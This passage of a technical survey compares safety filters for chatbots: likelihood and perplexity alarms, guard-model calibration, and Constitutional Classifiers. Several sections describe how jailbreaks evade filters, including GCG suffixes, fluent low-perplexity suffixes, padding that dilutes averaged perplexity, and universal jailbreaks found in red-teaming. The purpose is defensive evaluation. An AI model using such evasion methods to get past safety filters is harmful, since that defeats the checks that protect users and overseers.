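A discriminative classifier that had learned p(y|x) from the same model would report 0.998 for both texts. It could abstain when its probability was close to 0.5, but here it is confident. The generative classifier gives the same 0.998, but its p(x) shows that the second text is far less probable than usual. (Longer texts have lower probabilities, so an alarm should use the average per token.)

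### Unfamiliar images with high likelihoods

This method works only if unfamiliar inputs get low likelihoods, and often they don't. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a normalizing flow on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle photographs. They measured how many bits the model needed to encode each colour value in new images, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. On average, it needed 3.46 bits for CIFAR-10 test images but only 2.39 for photographs of house numbers, a kind of image it wasn't trained on. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the house numbers took about 3,300 fewer bits per image.

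The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. It also happened with two other kinds of generative model, one of which predicts an image pixel by pixel. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows did not help.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to the spread of the data. The house numbers have roughly the same average colour values as the CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them. Suppose a model is a normal distribution over 1,000 independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log-density of a point is a constant minus half its squared distance from the mean. A typical training point has a squared distance of about 1,000, which lowers its log-density by 500. If another dataset has the same mean but half the standard deviation, its points have a squared distance of about 250, which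 lowers their log-density by only 125. The model therefore gives them a much higher density than the training data, although the training distribution would almost never produce such points.

The explanation relies on an approximation and a simplified flow, but it correctly predicted that reducing an image's contrast would raise its likelihood. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per value. A language model may likewise assign a high likelihood to very repetitive text, since each repetition is easy to predict.

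### Correcting for the background

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) proposed a correction in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They assume that an input has a background part, such as the black area around an object, and a part that distinguishes the familiar data. The background can dominate the likelihood. In the clothing images, the share of black pixels correlated with the log-likelihood at 0.85.

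Their method trains a second model on damaged copies of the training data, in which random changes have destroyed most of the meaningful patterns but left the general statistics. The score is

log p(x) under the main model − log p(x) under the background model

A low score means the input is unfamiliar. The score is not the log-likelihood ratio between harmful and harmless text, because neither model represents a class. For text, subtracting the background model's log-probability could prevent some false alarms. Suppose a customer's message has a log-probability of −120, of which −90 comes from a long order number. If the background model also assigns −90 to the order number, the two values cancel out, and only the rest of the message affects the score.

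The table shows the AUROC for telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Likelihood alone | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.931 |
| DNA of known bacteria | DNA of bacteria discovered later | 0.626 | 0.755 |

On images, the correction turned a detector that was nearly always wrong into a good one. The DNA test is closer to a filter's problem, because it uses sequences of letters and the new bacteria are related to the known ones. In that test, the likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C, which varies between bacteria for reasons unrelated to whether a model has seen them. The correction helped, but the false-positive rate was still 47 percent at 80 percent recall. The confidence of an ordinary discriminative classifier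 had an AUROC of 0.634, slightly better than the uncorrected likelihood. Ren and colleagues used some unfamiliar data, different from the test data, to choose the amount of damage and other settings.

### A generative text classifier that abstains

In *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (2019), Gangal, Arora and colleagues applied both ideas to short requests for a digital assistant. They trained a generative LSTM like the one Yogatama and colleagues used, with one class for each kind of request, and used its p(x) to detect requests the assistant could not handle. They trained the background model on the same sentences with half the words replaced at random.

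They used two datasets. In the first, annotators wrote about 4,600 requests outside the assistant's abilities, such as "fix a pot of coffee". In the second, the researchers withheld some kinds of request from training and treated them as unfamiliar. The table gives the AUROC.

| Score | Newly written requests | Withheld kinds of request |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative, highest class probability | 0.708 | 0.935 |
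| Discriminative, distance from training proportions | 0.958 | 0.945 |
| Likelihood under a plain language model | 0.954 | 0.817 |
| p(x) from the generative classifier | 0.974 | 0.852 |
| p(x) with the best background model | 0.982 | 0.958 |

On the newly written requests, p(x) did far better than the discriminative classifier's highest probability. Gangal and colleagues closed much of that gap with a second discriminative score, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the class proportions in the training data. They reasoned that a classifier with no useful evidence should predict those proportions. On the withheld requests, both discriminative scores beat the uncorrected p(x). The corrected p(x) scored highest, but its lead of 1.3 points is smaller than the variation between runs.

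The second discriminative score may work less well in a safety filter, which often has only two classes. When the researchers merged the first dataset's 12 classes into three, the score's AUROC fell to 0.935 and varied much more between runs, while the AUROC of the generative classifier's p(x) stayed at 0.976.

A plain language model can estimate p(x) without labels, but the generative classifier's estimate, which uses them, was better by 2.0 points on one dataset and 3.5 on the other. However, the requests averaged only seven words, and nobody had written them to evade detection.

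Larger language models may not need a specially trained background model. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, 2024) uses the original pretrained model as the background and compares a text's likelihood under it with the text's likelihood under the fine-tuned model. An operator who has already fine-tuned a model on ordinary traffic could therefore compute the corrected score without further training.

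### Perplexity filters and garbled attacks

The best-known likelihood alarms for chatbots are perplexity filters, which researchers proposed in 2023 against a new kind of jailbreak. The attack, called GCG, adds a suffix to a harmful request and uses a search algorithm to find tokens that make the chatbot comply. The suffix usually looks like gibberish. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) log p(x)]

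so a text with an average log-probability of −3 per token has a perplexity of about 20, and one with an average of −8 has a perplexity of about 3,000.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated about 1,400 prompts with this attack and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90 percent had a perplexity above 1,000. But a few of the roughly 175,000 ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times as high as those of the attacks. Short phrases, program code, mathematics, misspellings and languages other than English raised perplexity. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), a single typo raises it from 137 for "This film is good" to 1,045 for "This film is goodd".

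Adding the length of the prompt as a second feature removed most of these false alarms, because the attacks were long and the strangest ordinary prompts were short. The resulting classifier caught 355 of 359 garbled attacks in the test data but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people. The data also included prompts that ended in a row of 20 exclamation marks, the starting point of the search. These had perplexities below 18, so strange text can have low perplexity if it is repetitive.

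*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested a filter that flags any prompt with a higher perplexity than every plain harmful request in the paper's dataset. By design, the filter let all of those plain requests through. It caught 99 to 100 percent of garbled attacks on five chat models, but it also flagged an average of 6.3 percent of ordinary instructions. If one prompt in 1,000 were a garbled attack, the filter would raise about 63 false alarms for every attack it caught.

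Perplexity is an average over the prompt, so a long message can also hide a suffix from the filter, just as padding lowers GeDi's length-normalized score. Jain and colleagues therefore tested a second filter that checks the prompt in windows of ten tokens and flags it if any window is too improbable. This filter flagged 8.9 percent of ordinary instructions.

They also changed the attack to search for suffixes with low perplexity. These suffixes almost always passed the first filter, and about 20 percent passed the windowed filter, but they jailbroke the model no more often than the request without a suffix. Attackers would need a better search method, and several soon appeared.

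### Why fluent attacks pass

Perplexity still identifies gibberish well. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), a small Llama model separated 128 machine-optimised strings from real chatbot queries almost perfectly. (The strings were secret inputs for identifying a model, not jailbreaks, but their makers used a method based on GCG.) The same paper notes that perplexity is the optimal statistic for deciding whether a text comes from the language model or from tokens drawn uniformly at random. If the vocabulary has V tokens, every text of n tokens has a probability of 1/Vⁿ under random drawing, so the log-likelihood ratio between the two is

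log p(x) − log(1/Vⁿ) = n × (log V − log perplexity)

A perplexity filter is in effect a generative classifier with two classes, ordinary text and random tokens. It would classify a fluent harmful request as ordinary text.

A well-written jailbreak can have a higher likelihood than a typical prompt. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) tested 28 kinds of hand-written jailbreak on three families of chat model. Harmless prompts had relatively high perplexity, so the paper describes the perplexity filter as performing "reverse detection".

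In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) tested detectors on newer attacks that search for effective, fluent suffixes. For each of six chat models, they collected 1,012 attacks, about a fifth of them garbled GCG suffixes, and chose 1,012 ordinary prompts whose perplexities matched those of the fluent attacks. Whole-prompt perplexity had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.51, about chance level, as the matching was meant to ensure. Windowed perplexity reached 0.77 to 0.91 with the best window size for each model.

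Their own detector looks for a lasting change within the prompt. At each token it measures the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when many next tokens seem plausible. It expresses this as a deviation Zₜ from the usual level in the operator's own instructions to the chatbot, and keeps a running total:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ)

The detector flags the prompt if the total passes a threshold. One surprising name might raise the total by 5, after which ordinary tokens bring it back towards zero. A suffix of 20 tokens, each only 0.8 above the usual level, raises the total by 16.

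This detector had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91. On Llama 2 7B, replacing entropy with the negative log-probability of each token raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.92. Token likelihoods can therefore reveal many fluent suffixes if the detector adds them up in sequence instead of averaging them over the prompt.

The false-positive rate is still high. Judging from the published figures, the entropy version on that model caught about 84 percent of attacks and flagged about 22 percent of ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 100 were an attack, the filter would raise about 25 false alarms for each attack caught. Real traffic might produce fewer, since the researchers chose difficult ordinary prompts. The attacks also all had machine-made suffixes, so the results do not extend to jailbreaks that people write.

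### Whether the alarm is worth having

Likelihood is useful in a filter as a second signal, mainly against garbled text and possibly against encoded text, but it is a weak reason to choose a generative classifier. The chat model already computes the probability of each token as it reads the prompt, so an operator with access to those probabilities can add a likelihood check to a discriminative filter with almost no extra computation. A generative classifier's p(x) may be somewhat more accurate, as it was for the assistant requests, but the classifier has to run every text through the network once per class.

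A discriminative filter can also abstain without estimating p(x). Yang and colleagues' filter, AdaptiveGuard, measures how far a prompt's hidden states are from those of familiar prompts. It detected unfamiliar jailbreaks with 95.5 percent recall and 96.8 percent precision, though its training included some jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar text.

How the operator uses the alarm matters more than how it is produced. Blocking every flagged prompt would turn away too many people whose prompts contain code, typos or a less common language. Jain and colleagues suggest applying other defences to those prompts instead. If the alarm flags 6 percent of ordinary traffic, a stronger filter has to check only that 6 percent, and a false alarm adds some computation and a short delay. People could also label a sample of the flagged prompts, which would give the operator early examples of a new attack.

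The reverse arrangement, in which the main filter checks only unusual prompts, is riskier. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested it on 17,297 prompts, of which 724 were attacks with suffixes. Their detector reduced calls to the first version of Llama Guard by 42 percent without lowering the F1 score. But the detector may classify a harmful request in plain English as ordinary, and Llama Guard would then never check it.

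## Guard models that answer safe or unsafe, and their calibration

The stronger filter that checks a prompt after an alarm is usually a guard model, and nearly all guard models are discriminative. A guard's verdicts can be accurate even when its probabilities are poorly calibrated, which is a problem for any operator who sets a threshold based on how bad each kind of error is or who corrects scores for the base rate.

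### From a verdict to a probability

Developers make a guard model by fine-tuning a language model on labelled conversations. Each example contains instructions, often with a list of harms, followed by the text to judge and the correct answer. Llama Guard is trained to answer "safe", or "unsafe" followed by a category of harm. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* reprints WildGuard's instructions, which are to judge whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal and whether the reply is harmful. The training loss is −log p(answer | instructions, text), so the model learns to predict the answer but not the text.

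A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Liu and colleagues keep only the logits of the two label words, z(unsafe) and z(safe), and compute

p(unsafe|x) = exp z(unsafe) / [exp z(unsafe) + exp z(safe)]

The log-odds of harm are therefore z(unsafe) − z(safe). This difference doesn't show whether the model was likely to give either label. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.06, "safe" has 0.02 and other words have the remaining 0.92, the formula still gives a 0.75 probability of harm.

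*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that two guard models sometimes answered a harmful prompt instead of classifying it, one in 13.6 percent of its responses and the other in 11.1 percent. An operator can prevent such answers by reading only the label probabilities, but should also check that the two labels together have most of the probability.

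The training loss probably contributes to overconfidence. Suppose a guard labels all its training texts correctly, giving the right label log-odds of 3, or a probability of 0.95. Doubling the log-odds to 6 changes no verdicts but cuts the average loss from 0.049 to 0.0025, so training keeps pushing the probabilities towards 0 and 1. If the guard then mislabels one in 20 new texts, its confidence of 0.998 is far too high, because it is right only 95% of the time.

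### How far off the probabilities are

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, 14.4 percent, and MD-Judge, which judges only replies, had the lowest on replies, 11.4 percent. The highest averages were about 28 percent on both tasks. Several guards, including WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, gave most of their verdicts with more than 90 percent confidence. Calibration also varied widely between benchmarks, with WildGuard's ECE on prompts ranging from 4.4 to 33.8 percent.

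A "safe" verdict was often less reliable than an "unsafe" one. On 1,725 test prompts from WildGuard's developers, Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.4 percent of the safe prompts and missed 34.9 percent of the harmful ones. These rates and the number of prompts of each kind imply that about 22 percent of its "safe" verdicts were wrong, compared with 8 percent of its "unsafe" ones.

Calibration was much worse on prompts that contained jailbreak attacks. The six guards that judge prompts had an average ECE of 50.8 percent on these prompts, compared with 21.1 percent on the ordinary benchmarks. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 percent on the prompts with attacks but an ECE of 34.9 percent.

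If the F1 score and the ECE describe the same verdicts, most of that 34.9 percent ECE must come from correct verdicts with too little confidence. An F1 of 92.8 percent means that at most 13.4 percent of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence cannot add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. Such underconfidence would be a nuisance for an operator who uses a high threshold, but less dangerous than confident mistakes.

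The guards were better calibrated on the replies to attacked prompts, with an average ECE of 20.3 percent. But a guard's verdict on a reply can depend too much on the prompt. When Liu and colleagues replaced replies with a blank, which is harmless after any prompt, Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9 percent after safe prompts and 16.4 percent after unsafe ones.

### Correcting the probabilities after training

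Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, T. With two labels, this means

corrected log-odds = log-odds / T

A T above 1 makes the guard less confident. With T = 3, log-odds of 6 become 2, and the probability falls from 0.998 to 0.88. The developer chooses the T that makes the correct labels in a held-out dataset most probable. Scaling never changes which label is more probable, so verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same. It also preserves the ranking of texts by risk.

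The gains depend on how closely the held-out data resemble the texts the guard will judge. Liu and colleagues fitted T on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applied it to all the benchmarks. Average ECE fell only from 21.3 to 19.8 percent on replies and from 21.1 to 20.5 percent on prompts. Fitting T on 100 examples from the same source as the test prompts lowered the original Llama Guard's ECE from 28.6 to 19.9 percent, while fitting it on XSTest lowered it only to 26.0 percent.

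*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) reports larger gains for six general-purpose models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, prompted to classify texts. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and temperature scaling cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The ECE of Google's Gemma 2 fell from 16.9 to 3.7 percent. Hu fitted T on one half of a pool of texts and measured ECE on the other half, so these gains are close to the best case.

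Contextual calibration requires no labelled data. It gives the guard a blank input, divides each label's probability on the actual input by its probability on the blank, and rescales the results to sum to one. The reasoning is that a blank contains no evidence, so a preference for either label must be bias. For five of the six guards that judge prompts, the method reduced average ECE from 22.4 to 20.9 percent. On attacked prompts, it reduced the average for all six from 50.8 to 43.9 percent. On ordinary replies, it worsened calibration for seven of the nine guards.

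The reasoning behind contextual calibration is doubtful for a safety filter, because a blank prompt is harmless. WildGuard gave the blank prompt a 99.5 percent probability of being safe. Contextual calibration treats this as bias and multiplies the odds of harm for every prompt by 199, so any prompt with an original probability of harm above 0.5 percent becomes "unsafe". With this correction, WildGuard's ECE fell to 0.1 percent on a benchmark in which every prompt was harmful, but rose from 33.8 to 58.7 percent on one in which most were safe. In real traffic, where harmful prompts are rare, the correction would cause many false alarms.

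Even with a well-chosen temperature, the operator has to correct for the base rate. For a guard trained on an even mix and traffic with one harmful text in 100, the correction subtracts 4.6 from the log-odds, so a raw score of 6 gives a probability of 0.80. If the guard was overconfident and the score should have been divided by a temperature of 3, the corrected log-odds are 6/3 − 4.6 = −2.6, a probability of 0.07. An error that hardly matters on a balanced benchmark can therefore change the classification when harm is rare.

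Developers can also train a guard to estimate the degree of risk. *ProbGuard* (2026) compares a guard's risk estimates for the early part of a reply with targets derived from language models' output distributions. Its ECE measures agreement with those targets rather than with human labels of finished texts, so it is not comparable with the figures above.

### Ten copies of one clue

Naive Bayes is often overconfident for a different reason: it double counts related clues. Suppose harmful and harmless texts are equally common, and a text contains ten clues, each twice as common in harmful texts as in harmless ones. If the clues are independent within each class, the odds of harm are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. If they always appear together, they amount to a single clue, and the correct odds are 2 to 1. Naive Bayes calculates 1,024 to 1 in both cases, so in the second it reports a probability of harm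 of 0.999 when the true one is 0.67.

The verdict is still right, because both probabilities are above 0.5. Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, showed that naive Bayes can make the best possible decisions even when its probabilities are badly wrong. On 28 datasets, many with clearly dependent features, it averaged 79.1 percent accuracy, compared with 77.2 percent for a standard decision-tree learner, and it was more accurate than the decision tree on 19 of the datasets.

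Nguyen and O'Connor (2015), in *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*, observed the same split between verdicts and probabilities on short texts. They trained naive Bayes and logistic regression on 100,000 tweets to recognise which ones had originally contained a smiley. Naive Bayes had a slightly higher F1, 73.8 against 72.9 percent, but its calibration error was more than twice as large, 0.105 against 0.041. (This measure squares the gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so it is not the same as ECE.)

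A safety filter can rarely rely on inaccurate probabilities to give correct verdicts, because harm is rare and some errors are worse than others. If one text in 100 is harmful, a text with ten duplicates of a clue that doubles the odds of harm has true odds of 2 to 99, a probability of 0.02. Naive Bayes doubles the odds once for each duplicate and gets 1,024 to 99, or 0.91, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would block the text. Ten copies of a clue can also outweigh several independent clues that support the opposite verdict.

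One remedy is to leave out highly correlated features, as Langley and Sage (1994) tried to do in *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers*. According to Domingos and Pazzani, this improved accuracy on some datasets and made little difference on others.

Developers can also correct a generative classifier's probabilities after training. In the example with equally common classes, temperature scaling with T = 10 reduces log 1,024 to log 2, which gives the correct probability of 0.67. But a single temperature works only if every text repeats its evidence to the same degree. For a text with three copies of the clue, the same T would give 0.55 instead of 0.67.

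*Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) applies a more flexible method, beta calibration, to naive Bayes on medical data:

corrected log-odds = a log p + b log(1 − p) + c

where p is the original probability, and a, b and c are numbers fitted to labelled data. Temperature scaling is the special case with a = 1/T, b = −1/T and c = 0. The extra freedom allows different corrections for high and low probabilities, but it still cannot distinguish two texts with the same score, one of which repeats its evidence more than the other.

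### Does a full language model count each clue once?

In principle, a class-conditional language model avoids double counting because it predicts each token from the tokens before it. If ten clues always appear together, then after reading the first, an exact model gives the other nine a probability of 1 whichever label comes before the text. Those nine add log 1 − log 1 = 0 to the log-likelihood ratio, and the odds stay at 2 to 1.

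A trained model will learn this only approximately. If each repeated clue still raised the odds by a factor of 1.2, the final odds would be about 10 to 1, a probability of 0.91 instead of 0.67. That is much better than naive Bayes but still overconfident, and the error grows with the number of repetitions. GeDi's length normalization was a response to this kind of accumulation.

A generative model that takes context into account can also be underconfident. Nguyen and O'Connor compared two classifiers that label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or another part of speech. The generative one models each word given its label and each label given the previous label. It tended to be very underconfident, while the discriminative one, which had the same accuracy, was overconfident but better calibrated overall. So a developer cannot assume that generative scores are too extreme and just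 make them less extreme.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how well an autoregressive class-conditional language model is calibrated on harmful text. Kasa and colleagues trained models from scratch on other kinds of text and found that, when data was scarce, putting the label first usually gave better calibration than putting it last. That result does not settle whether a pretrained generative filter would be better calibrated than a guard model.

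### A guard that scores the text under both labels

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, come closest to an answer with LLaDA-Guard, which they built from a masked diffusion language model with eight billion parameters. LLaDA-Guard hides some of the text's tokens and predicts them from the visible ones, once with the label "unsafe" and once with "safe". Its score estimates

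log p(text|unsafe) − log p(text|safe)

When LLaDA-Guard judges a reply, both probabilities also depend on the prompt. LLaDA-Guard predicts hidden text and applies Bayes' rule, whereas the diffusion model that Kasa and colleagues tested predicted a hidden label. By default, LLaDA-Guard hides 15 percent of the tokens and averages over three random selections of hidden tokens for each of the two labels, so it needs six passes, while an ordinary guard needs one to score its verdict.

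Hiding so few tokens could make the guard undercount repeated evidence, which is the opposite of naive Bayes's error. If a text contains ten copies of a clue and the model hides one or two, it can predict the hidden copies from the visible ones under either label. The clue then adds almost nothing to the score, although it should double the odds. The training loss can partly compensate because, like GeDi's, it combines a generative part with a discriminative part that directly trains the probabilities the guard calculates from its score.

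Averaged over seven test datasets, LLaDA-Guard had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the 13 guards tested, at 8.8 percent, compared with 9.5 percent for Llama Guard 3, 10.9 for WildGuard and 13.8 for the largest Qwen3Guard. LLaDA-Guard's average F1 on the six datasets with both safe and unsafe texts was 84.9 percent, about the same as WildGuard's 84.8.

LLaDA-Guard's lead in calibration is fragile. One dataset, BeaverTails, accounts for about 40 percent of Llama Guard 3's total calibration error across the seven datasets. Without it, Llama Guard 3 has the lower error, at 6.7 percent compared with 7.9 percent for LLaDA-Guard. Results for the same guard on the same benchmark also vary between studies. On ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts, Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 19.8 percent for WildGuard, while Lek and colleagues measured 8.0 percent. That difference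 is much larger than LLaDA-Guard's lead over any of its closest rivals.

Lek and colleagues also had LLaDA-Guard predict the verdict directly, with the same weights. Scoring the text under each label gave a higher F1 than direct prediction on all five datasets used for the comparison, by an average of 4.1 percentage points. But LLaDA-Guard was never trained to predict a verdict, so direct prediction was a weak baseline. They also do not report its ECE. This comparison is closer to a fair test of generative filters than the jailbreak detector of Li, Karan and Chen, but it is still not a matched comparison with a guard model.

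The generative score seems to help with the problem Liu and colleagues found with blank replies. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of replies flagged rose by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. It barely changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, two discriminative guards that have separate instructions for judging prompts and replies. A developer can therefore get the same or a larger benefit without a generative model.

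### Accuracy on prompts the guard has not seen

A guard's calibration on public benchmarks is of little use if its accuracy falls on new prompts. Young tested ten guards on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0 percent, but its accuracy fell to 33.8 percent on the new ones.

Part of this drop comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only ten of the new ones were. A guard that labels nearly everything safe would therefore do much worse on the new set even if its ability to detect harm stayed the same. The table separates the effect of the prompt mix from changes in harm detection for five guards. The recall ranges are calculated from the published accuracies and cover every possible number of correct verdicts on the ten harmless prompts.

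| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Recall, public prompts | Recall, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

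Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and the larger Granite Guardian caught a far smaller share of harmful prompts in the new set than in the old one. Llama Guard 3 caught about the same share in both, so its 26-point drop in accuracy comes from the different mix of prompts.

Young recommends judging guards mainly by how well their accuracy holds up on new prompts, and singles out the smaller Granite Guardian because its accuracy dropped only slightly. But that guard caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and flagged about a third of the harmless ones. Its accuracy had little room to drop because it was not much better than guessing to begin with.

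Besides being unfamiliar, the new prompts may be harder than the public ones. Young wrote them to test weaknesses that the public prompts did not cover. He acknowledges that the results cannot prove that the guards were trained on the public prompts. A fairer test of memorisation would include new prompts in the style of the public ones.

A guard's confidence in its choice between two labels is never below 50 percent, so a guard that is right 33.8 percent of the time has an ECE of at least 16.2 percent. Temperature scaling cannot reduce the ECE further, because even a very high temperature cannot lower confidence below 50 percent. If Qwen3Guard were as confident on these prompts as most guards are elsewhere, its ECE would be far higher.

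### Specialised guards and prompted general models

An operator can also prompt a general-purpose model to classify texts. Hu compared six such models with four guards on about 1,200 texts, half of them harmful, from six benchmarks. The row for Qwen2.5 32B, the most accurate of the general-purpose models, is calculated from its results on each benchmark.

| System | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed | ECE |
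|---|---|---|---|
| Six general models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 20.2% | 8.7% | 13.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The guards raised fewer false alarms and were better calibrated than the average general model, but Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma missed far more harmful content. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which partly explains its low recall. Qwen2.5 32B came close to WildGuard without safety fine-tuning, although it is more than four times as large. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because each one's training data overlapped with one of the benchmarks.

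The guards' better calibration is a weak reason to choose them if the operator has labelled examples. After temperature scaling, five of the six general models had an ECE between 3.5 and 5.1 percent, lower than any guard's, though Hu did not rescale the guards. Scaling requires access to token probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide. GPT-5.4 mini, one such model, flagged 9.7 percent of harmless texts and missed 19.4 percent of harmful ones in a version of the test with a seventh benchmark. The comparison did not include the strongest current models, which might do better.

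General models' answers can change with how the operator asks the question. Hu had models choose between answers labeled A and B, then swapped the letters. The swap raised the share of acceptable actions that OLMo 2 flagged from 3 to 73 percent on descriptions of everyday moral choices. An operator who changes the instructions should measure false positives and false negatives again before relying on the old threshold.

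Good calibration also does not guarantee that a model's mistakes will be among its least confident verdicts. OLMo 2 had one of the lowest ECEs among the general models but missed 54 percent of harmful texts across the seven benchmarks. If people reviewed the half of its verdicts with the lowest confidence, 24.7 percent of the remaining verdicts would be wrong, down from 32.2 percent for all verdicts. For Gemma 2, the same review would reduce the error rate from 17.3 to 8.4 percent. Operators who can have people review verdicts should compare models by the errors left after review. Temperature scaling cannot reduce these errors because it does not change which verdicts have the lowest confidence.

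## Constitutional Classifiers: a discriminative filter at scale

The best-documented discriminative filters are Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic has measured how often they block real users' requests and has paid outsiders to attack them for thousands of hours. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to most of the harmful questions in a field. Someone building a weapon needs many correct answers, so a jailbreak that works only once is much less dangerous.

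### From written rules to training examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts from a constitution, a plain-language list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. For chemical weapons, the list forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals and permits explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model then writes prompts covering the categories, along with harmful and harmless replies. Sharma and colleagues use a model that was not trained to refuse, and another model filters out any remaining refusals so that the classifier doesn't learn from refusals labelled as harmful replies.

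Sharma and colleagues then augment the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, often combining several of these changes. Each example keeps its original label. They also add a fixed set of harmless texts.

Adding training examples generated from the permitted side of the constitution improved robustness by more than 40 percent over training with the fixed harmless set alone. These examples cover harmless chemistry, harms unrelated to chemistry, and everyday topics, and leaving out any of the three made the classifiers worse. Perspective's developers had used a similar remedy when they added harmless comments about identity groups.

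The 2025 system has one classifier for prompts and another for replies. The prompt classifier works like a guard model, predicting a verdict after the text. The reply classifier gives a score after every token, which estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. Its training loss is

λ × next-token loss + sum of the classification losses at every token

The classifier is discriminative even though its next-token loss resembles the generative part of GeDi's loss. No label precedes the text, so the network learns p(x) rather than p(x|y).

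During training, Sharma and colleagues gradually replace each token's score with the highest score so far in the text. This matches how the filter is used, since one high score ends the reply. It also prevents harmless text after a harmful passage from lowering the score, which can happen when a generative classifier adds up or averages evidence over a whole text.

### A generative model supplies the examples

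Asking a language model for harmful or harmless text amounts to sampling from p(x|y), with a written description in place of the class token. Min et al. and Kumar et al. used similar descriptions to score existing texts. In Constitutional Classifiers, the generative model only writes examples, and a discriminative model classifies the text.

With unlimited examples and a flexible enough network, the classification loss is lowest when the classifier's output equals the probability that Bayes' rule would give for the distributions the examples came from. The classifier therefore approximates a generative classifier without computing p(x|y). This helps because sampling a text can be much easier than computing its probability. Translating and paraphrasing an example takes a few steps, but computing the exact probability of the result would require summing over every original text and every series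 of changes that could have produced it.

Synthetic data weakens one argument for generative classifiers, that they need fewer labelled examples. An operator with only 50 real examples of a new harm could describe the harm in a few sentences and generate thousands more. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers became substantially more robust with more training data, so the discriminative approach still needs many examples, but producing them takes computation instead of human labour. A generative classifier could learn from the same examples, but when labels are plentiful, Liang and Jordan's analysis favours discriminative training unless the generative model is nearly correct.

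The argument still partly holds, because 50,000 synthetic prompts are less informative than 50,000 real ones. They repeat patterns typical of the model that wrote them, and they may not resemble what attackers write. Labels can also be wrong. Sharma and colleagues left one source of automatically generated attacks out of their improved system because its supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories. And an operator whose only language model refuses to write harmful text can't easily generate examples of the harmful class.

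### The 2025 results

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that was too strict for real use, refusing about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. About 183 people together spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it. None found a universal jailbreak that got the guarded model to answer all ten test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

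The improved system was far less strict. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post accompanying the paper, describes a test on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. Jailbreaks succeeded 86 percent of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4 percent of the time with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), an increase that was not statistically significant. They increased computation by 23.7 percent.

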